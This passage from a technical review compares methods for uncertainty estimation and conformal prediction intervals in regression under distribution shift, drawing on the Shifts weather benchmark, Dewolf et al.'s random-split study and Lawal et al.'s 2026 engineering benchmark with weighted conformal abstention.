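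Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can depend more on accuracy than on uncertainty when most errors are similar in size. They also report a score based on whether the uncertainties identify forecasts within 1°C of the truth. This score gives less weight to extreme errors but still combines accuracy and ranking.

Like the referral test, R-AUC uses only the order of the stated uncertainties, not their size. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* and measured ENCE, which compares predicted and actual errors within groups. ENCE was 3.55 for one CatBoost model and 1.08 for the ensemble. A value of 1.08 means that errors in some groups were more than twice the stated standard deviations, so even the ensemble was badly overconfident in those groups. Their proposed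 replacement for R-AUC combines ENCE with the variation in the predicted standard deviations, so it also fails to show which of two properties improved.

For the CatBoost ensemble, total variance identified inaccurate forecasts better than disagreement between the members did. Disagreement was better at separating shifted rows from familiar ones, with an AUC of 78% compared with 66% for total variance.

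Further experiments suggest that much of the extra error on shifted rows would remain without the shift. When Malinin and colleagues added training data from the missing months, the CatBoost ensemble's RMSE on the shifted rows fell from 2.37 to 2.16. Adding the missing climates instead lowered it to 2.26, and adding both lowered it to 2.04. That is still well above the 1.52 on familiar rows, so temperatures in snow and polar climates are probably harder to predict even with suitable training data.

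### Computing time in the two benchmarks

Neither benchmark includes computation in its scores. Gustafsson and colleagues report that training 20 networks on one dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so a single network took about 72 minutes and an ensemble of five about six hours. They used the same training settings for all datasets, which saved tuning time but may have suited some tasks better than others. Malinin and colleagues trained their CatBoost models in under eight hours on a laptop. The benchmarks do not compare prediction times or test ensembles against single models with the same total computation.

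This omission favours large ensembles, particularly in a competition. Bondarenko's winning entry averaged 20 networks with 18 hidden layers each, and the leaderboard did not penalise its size. Lakara and colleagues suggested including memory and computation in future scores. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) added tasks on brain scans and the power use of cargo ships. They named computation and memory as the main drawback of ensembles but kept R-AUC, which measures neither. More recently, *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) includes both the weather and ship tasks in its tests of robustness to shift.

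## Engineering regression in 2026: three degrees of shift on seven public datasets

Most comparisons of prediction intervals on tabular data still split the rows at random, as the 2015 protocol did. In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues published an alternative that splits each of seven public engineering datasets, five of them from the 2015 protocol, along a physical variable such as the age of the concrete or the speed of a ship. The test rows then come from conditions the model has rarely or never seen. The closest earlier study, which they set out to answer, used random splits throughout.

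### The random-split comparison

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) tested 90% prediction intervals on ten datasets with 135 to 52,397 rows, using 50 random splits of each. It ran most methods twice, once trained on all the training rows and once trained on half of them, with the other half used for a conformal adjustment. The table gives results for two of the datasets, with interval widths in standard deviations of the target.

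| Method | Concrete coverage: before / after | Concrete width: before / after | Power Plant coverage: before / after | Power Plant width: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, spread only | 58% / 90% | 0.53 / 1.35 | 35% / 90% | 0.20 / 0.76 |
| Dropout with a noise term | 94% / 90% | 1.21 / 1.28 | 94% / 90% | 0.83 / 0.74 |
| Deep ensemble | 93% / 89% | 1.19 / 1.32 | 94% / 90% | 0.82 / 0.73 |
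| Quantile regression | 91% / 90% | 1.21 / 1.32 | 92% / 90% | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| Gaussian process | 89% / 90% | 1.01 / 1.23 | 92% / 90% | 0.76 / 0.74 |

The first version of dropout did badly because its intervals used only the spread of the sampled predictions and left out the noise in the data. Adding a predicted noise term raised its coverage on Concrete from 58% to 94%.

The adjustment leaves less data for training. On Concrete, only about 400 rows remained to train the networks, so the deep ensemble's intervals became 11% wider even though its coverage fell from 93% to 89%. On Power Plant, which has nine times as many rows, the adjustment made the ensemble's intervals narrower. When Dewolf and colleagues used 75% of the rows for training instead of 50%, interval widths fell by 7% on average and coverage hardly changed.

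After the adjustment, average coverage was between 89% and 91% for every method and dataset except the exact Gaussian process on Naval, where it was 86%. That shortfall is too large to be chance with thousands of calibration rows, so it may come from a numerical problem. The other results are close to the coverage that conformal prediction guarantees for random splits. They don't show what coverage would be for concrete older than any in the training data.

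### The three test conditions

Lawal and colleagues chose one shift variable for each dataset and built three tests from it:

- Random split: keep only the rows at or below a threshold, and divide them at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing.
- Soft shift: assign each row to the training source with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.5z)), where z is the shift variable in standard deviations from its mean, and test on the rest.
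- Hard shift: train on rows at or below the threshold and test on rows above it.

Under soft shift, a row one standard deviation below the mean has an 82% chance of being assigned to the source, and one that is one standard deviation above has an 18% chance. The two groups therefore overlap, but the test set contains mostly high values. The table describes the hard shift.

| Dataset | Quantity to predict | Training conditions | Test conditions |
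|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing area up to 25% | Glazing area of 40% |
| Power Plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
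| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of simulated jet engines | One type of fault | That fault and a second type |
| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

In the first five datasets, every hard-shift prediction is an extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs mostly stay within the training range, but their relationship to the target is different. For example, winter weather and ageing change how the sensor responds to the same amount of carbon monoxide.

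The 12 methods include a Gaussian process, mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble of five. Another, NGBoost, builds decision trees in sequence to predict a mean and a standard deviation. Three more predict quantiles, using a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network. The last four are conformal: split conformal prediction, a conformal Gaussian process, conformalised quantile regression (CQR) and a weighted form of CQR. CQR here applies to boosted trees the same adjustment that Gustafsson and colleagues applied to their image models.

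Lawal and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds on at most 3,000 training rows. They tuned every method on source data only, because an engineer choosing settings before deployment has no labels from the new conditions.

### Coverage and accuracy under shift

The table gives averages over the seven datasets for 95% intervals. The "worst group" is the subgroup with the lowest coverage, such as one band of concrete ages. Width and RMSE are fractions of the target's range.

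| Method | Random split | Soft shift: all / worst group | Hard shift | Hard-shift width | Hard-shift RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% / 81% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.362 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% / 85% | 65% | 0.31 | 0.229 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% / 72% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.185 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% / 79% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% / 90% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.214 |
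| Split conformal | 96% | 89% / 79% | 48% | 0.22 | 0.180 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% / 83% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.190 |

Soft shift did little damage on average, but coverage in the worst group was usually 5 to 10 points below the mean. On Concrete, Yacht and Naval, the groups are ranges of the shift variable, so the worst group tends to be the part of the test set that least resembles the training data.

Under hard shift, the kind of shift mattered more than the choice of method. Excluding weighted CQR, which can abstain, the methods covered an average of 46% of test points on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. Even the milder failures persisted, as on Air Quality, where a Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of hours in each month from December to March. It had covered at least 93% of held-out hours from the earlier period, so validation on those months did not reveal the coming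 drop.

Split conformal prediction had the lowest RMSE under hard shift but covered only 48% of the test points. Its intervals extended an average of 0.11 of the target's range on either side of the prediction, less than its RMSE of 0.18. The deep ensemble's errors were twice as large, but it covered more points because its intervals were nearly twice as wide.

However, coverage tended to fall more where error grew more. From the random split to the hard shift, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 combinations of method and dataset. Much of this is arithmetic, since larger errors must reduce coverage if the intervals stay the same width. The growth in error depended heavily on the dataset, with typical factors ranging from 1.4 on Power Plant to 70 on Yacht. A rise in error after deployment is therefore a useful warning that coverage may have fallen, but engineers cannot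 find the method with the safest intervals by comparing RMSE.

*SteelAgent* (2026) reports the same pattern for the tensile strength of steel. Its 90% CQR intervals had similar average widths in every test, from 357 to 412 megapascals, but their coverage ranged from 91.0% down to 37.6%. Coverage was lowest when an entire data source was held out.

### What the models predict beyond their data

The building-energy data show why tree models fail. A decision tree splits the training rows into groups at certain input values and gives every row in a group the same prediction. A tree trained on glazing areas up to 25% has no split above 25%, so it treats a building with 40% glazing like one with 25%.

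Lawal and colleagues set every training building to each glazing level in turn and averaged the predictions. At 40% glazing, the observed average was 25.4 kWh/m². The quantile forest and CQR both predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5, while the Gaussian process reverted towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9.

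The tree models' intervals stay fixed along with their predictions. On this dataset, the tree-based methods without weighting covered 2% to 4% of the hard-shift points. These included two methods with a conformal adjustment, whose margin came from errors at familiar glazing levels.

Gaussian processes widen their intervals with distance from the training data, which gave them the highest coverage of the methods that never abstain. The conformal version's intervals were on average 0.67 times as wide as the target's range, so they often excluded little. Its coverage averaged 75%, but it was 100% on Concrete and 32% on Yacht.

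The deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they tended to be wider where its errors were larger. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between its interval widths and its errors was 0.65, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods. Multiplying all the ensemble's widths by one factor might therefore restore much of the lost coverage. Finding that factor would probably require labels from the new conditions, and Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on source data would work.

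### Weighted conformal prediction and abstention

Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration error equally. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration points that resemble the new data. The weight w(x) is the density of input x in the new data divided by its density in the source. For a new input with weight w*, calibration point i receives the share

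pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w*).

The method assigns the new input's share, w* divided by the same total, to an infinite error because the true error is unknown. For a 95% interval, it sorts the errors and finds the one at which the running total of shares reaches 95%. If the new input's share is above 5%, the other shares add up to less than 95%, so the interval is infinite. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the general condition that the interval is infinite exactly when the calibration shares add up to less than the target coverage. Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval as an abstention.

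The guarantee holds if the weights are correct, the new inputs fall where the source distribution has some density, and the relationship between input and target has not changed. Users can estimate the weights without new labels by training a classifier to tell new inputs from source inputs. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They drew a shifted test set using known weights and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted points but 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted points to 90.8% with the known weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

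Weighting also shrinks the useful amount of calibration data. A common measure is

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose there are 100 calibration points, of which 90 have weight 0.1 and ten have weight 5. The weights add up to 59, and the effective sample size is about 14. A new input with weight 0.1 has 0.2% of the total weight and gets a finite interval, while one with weight 5 has 5/64, or 7.8%, and gets an infinite interval. The inputs typical of the new conditions therefore get infinite intervals, even though ten calibration points resemble them. If all 100 points and the new input had equal weights, the new input's share would be 1%.

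Lawal and colleagues found this effect under soft shift. In the table, coverage refers only to the points that weighted CQR answered.

| Dataset | Soft shift: effective sample / abstained / coverage | Hard shift: effective sample / abstained / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 / 26% / 95% | 60 / 97% / 67% |
| Energy | 12 / 54% / 94% | 47 / 100% / – |
| Power Plant | 172 / 0% / 97% | 46 / 95% / 93% |
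| Yacht | 7 / 76% / 90% | 10 / 100% / – |
| Naval | 130 / 0% / 94% | 86 / 100% / – |
| C-MAPSS | 203 / 1% / 96% | 367 / 37% / 97% |
| Air Quality | 125 / 0% / 97% | 33 / 68% / 95% |

Poorly estimated weights could also have caused the soft-shift abstentions. To check, Lawal and colleagues repeated the test with the exact weights, which their formula for assigning rows provides. On the six datasets where this was possible, the method abstained on 28% of points when using exact weights and 26% when using estimated ones. More calibration data would probably help more than better weight estimates.

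On those six datasets, ordinary CQR covered 91% of all points, and weighted CQR covered 95% of the points on which it did not abstain. Some of this improvement may come from abstaining on the harder points. Power Plant and Naval are clearer evidence for the weighting itself, since weighted CQR kept coverage there at 97% and 94% without abstaining.

Under hard shift, weighted CQR abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% for the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is the right response when the source contains nothing comparable. The effective sample size would not have revealed the problem, so users need to monitor the abstention rate as well. On Concrete and Energy, the effective sample size was larger under hard shift than under soft shift, because it depends only on the calibration points' weights and not on the new input's weight.

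Even when the method gives an answer, that answer may not be reliable. On Concrete, it answered about eight points per run and covered only 67% of them. On C-MAPSS and Air Quality, it covered 97% and 95% of the points it answered, but this coverage was not guaranteed, because weighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and target.

### Tuning on source data

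Lawal and colleagues compared each tuned model with the same method at its default settings, across eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds. They measured how much tuning improved the interval score on source validation rows and on the test set. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 on random splits and 0.40 under soft shift, so tuning gains carried over to some extent, but it was only 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned model beat the default in 59% of cases on random splits, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift.

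Tuning changed individual results under hard shift a great deal, but in both directions. The Gaussian process's default kernel assumes a very smooth function. On Naval, it gave intervals that covered every hard-shift point but were twice as wide as the target's range. Tuning selected a kernel for rougher functions, and coverage fell to 80% and width to 1.39 times the range. An interval from the lowest to the highest value in the dataset would have been narrower than either and covered every point, although a user might not know that range in advance.

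For the conformal Gaussian process, the tuned kernel cut coverage on Naval from 100% to 54% but raised it on Energy from 25% to 72%. Kernels that fit the source data almost equally well can differ widely outside it, and validation on source data cannot identify the right one. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels or network designs when a model will have to extrapolate. Band and colleagues added shifted examples to the validation set, which requires some labels from the new conditions.

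### Calibrating on whole engines

C-MAPSS contains many measurements of each engine as it wears out. The main benchmark assigns whole engines to training, calibration or testing. In a separate experiment, Lawal and colleagues chose the calibration rows at random, so the same engine could appear in both training and calibration. The test engines still appeared in neither.

Without any shift, this cut the coverage of split conformal prediction from 96% to 90%. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage fell from 90% to 78%. The intervals narrowed from 0.66 to 0.50 of the target's range. The other three conformal methods lost between one and five points of coverage.

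A model predicts new rows from an engine in its training data more accurately than rows from other engines. The calibration errors are therefore too small, which makes the conformal margin too narrow for new engines. The same problem arises with repeated measurements from one patient, building or sensor.

Lawal and colleagues applied this rule only to the engines. They split Yacht and Concrete by row, so their random-split results have the weakness described earlier: the same hulls and mixes appear in both training and test data. Their hard-shift tests have a similar problem, since most of the older concrete probably comes from mixes that are also in the training data at a younger age.

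### Statistical power and missing runtimes

Lawal and colleagues compared the methods with a Friedman test, which ranks them on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. Ranked by interval score, the 11 methods that always answer did not differ significantly on random splits (p = 0.23), under soft shift (p = 0.24) or under hard shift (p = 0.63).

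With seven datasets, only very large differences could have been significant. In the Nemenyi test, a common follow-up test, two of 11 methods must differ by about 5.7 places in average rank. The largest gap under hard shift was 3.5 places, between the quantile forest at 4.4 and NGBoost at 7.9. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 19 datasets. This benchmark is therefore too small to rank the methods, which may still differ in quality. The five seeds do not help, because they repeat the same seven problems.

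The fall in coverage is much better supported. Nine of the 11 methods had a statistically significant drop under hard shift, by 32 to 48 percentage points on average. The exceptions were the two Gaussian-process methods, whose results varied too much between datasets for the drop to be significant.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 to 128 units, and the 3,000-row cap removed most of the training data from the larger tables. These limits suit Gaussian processes better than deep learning. Each dataset also has only one shift variable and one threshold, so the benchmark cannot show how quickly coverage falls as test conditions move further from the training data.

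Lawal and colleagues report no training or prediction times, so the computation can be only partly judged from the settings. Dropout beat the deep ensemble by five points in hard-shift coverage, but it needed 100 network runs per prediction, while the ensemble needed five. The Gaussian process was exact up to 2,000 training rows and approximate above that.

Dewolf and colleagues also give no running times, reporting only that exact Gaussian processes exceeded their time limit on the two largest tables. If computation grows with the cube of the number of rows, the smaller of these tables, with 40,949 rows, needs about 40 times as much as Naval, the largest table on which the exact method finished. Without running times, neither study can show which method gives the best intervals for a fixed amount of computation.

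### Other ways to shift a UCI table

Adding noise to the test inputs is simpler than finding a physical variable. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) does this on six UCI tables and reports that its method's confidence fell clearly. But the altered rows may describe impossible mixes or buildings, and they keep their original targets, so the test resembles a faulty sensor more than a new operating condition.

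Another approach is to leave a gap in the training data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) sorts the rows of eight UCI tables by one input and holds out the middle third. The model has training data on both sides of the gap, so predicting inside it is usually easier than predicting outside the training range.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) used K-means clustering, which groups rows with similar inputs, to divide Boston, Concrete and Wine into two clusters each. The more spread-out cluster supplied 90% of the training rows, and the more compact one supplied 90% of the test rows. Because each set contains some rows from both clusters, this split is closer to the soft shift than to the hard one. Training on the more varied cluster may also make the task easier than training on the compact one.

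Slavutsky and Blei's method, VIDS, is a form of variational inference in which the prior over the weights depends on the inputs for which predictions are needed. It learns from many small random samples of the training data, some of which differ from the whole by chance and so imitate a shift. Over ten repetitions, VIDS had a lower average RMSE on all three tables than three methods that take account of an input's distance from the training data. Each repetition took less than seven minutes on two processors, but the paper does not give separate times for the methods.

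On simulated data, VIDS also had the lowest calibration error in a classification task and was the only method whose stated spread followed the true noise in a regression task. For the three UCI tables, the paper reports only RMSE, without coverage, width or likelihood. Those results are evidence of better point predictions under a cluster shift, but they cannot show whether the uncertainty estimates were better, because a method can have a low RMSE and poor coverage. In the engineering benchmark, the intervals from the method with the lowest RMSE under hard shift missed more than half of the true values.
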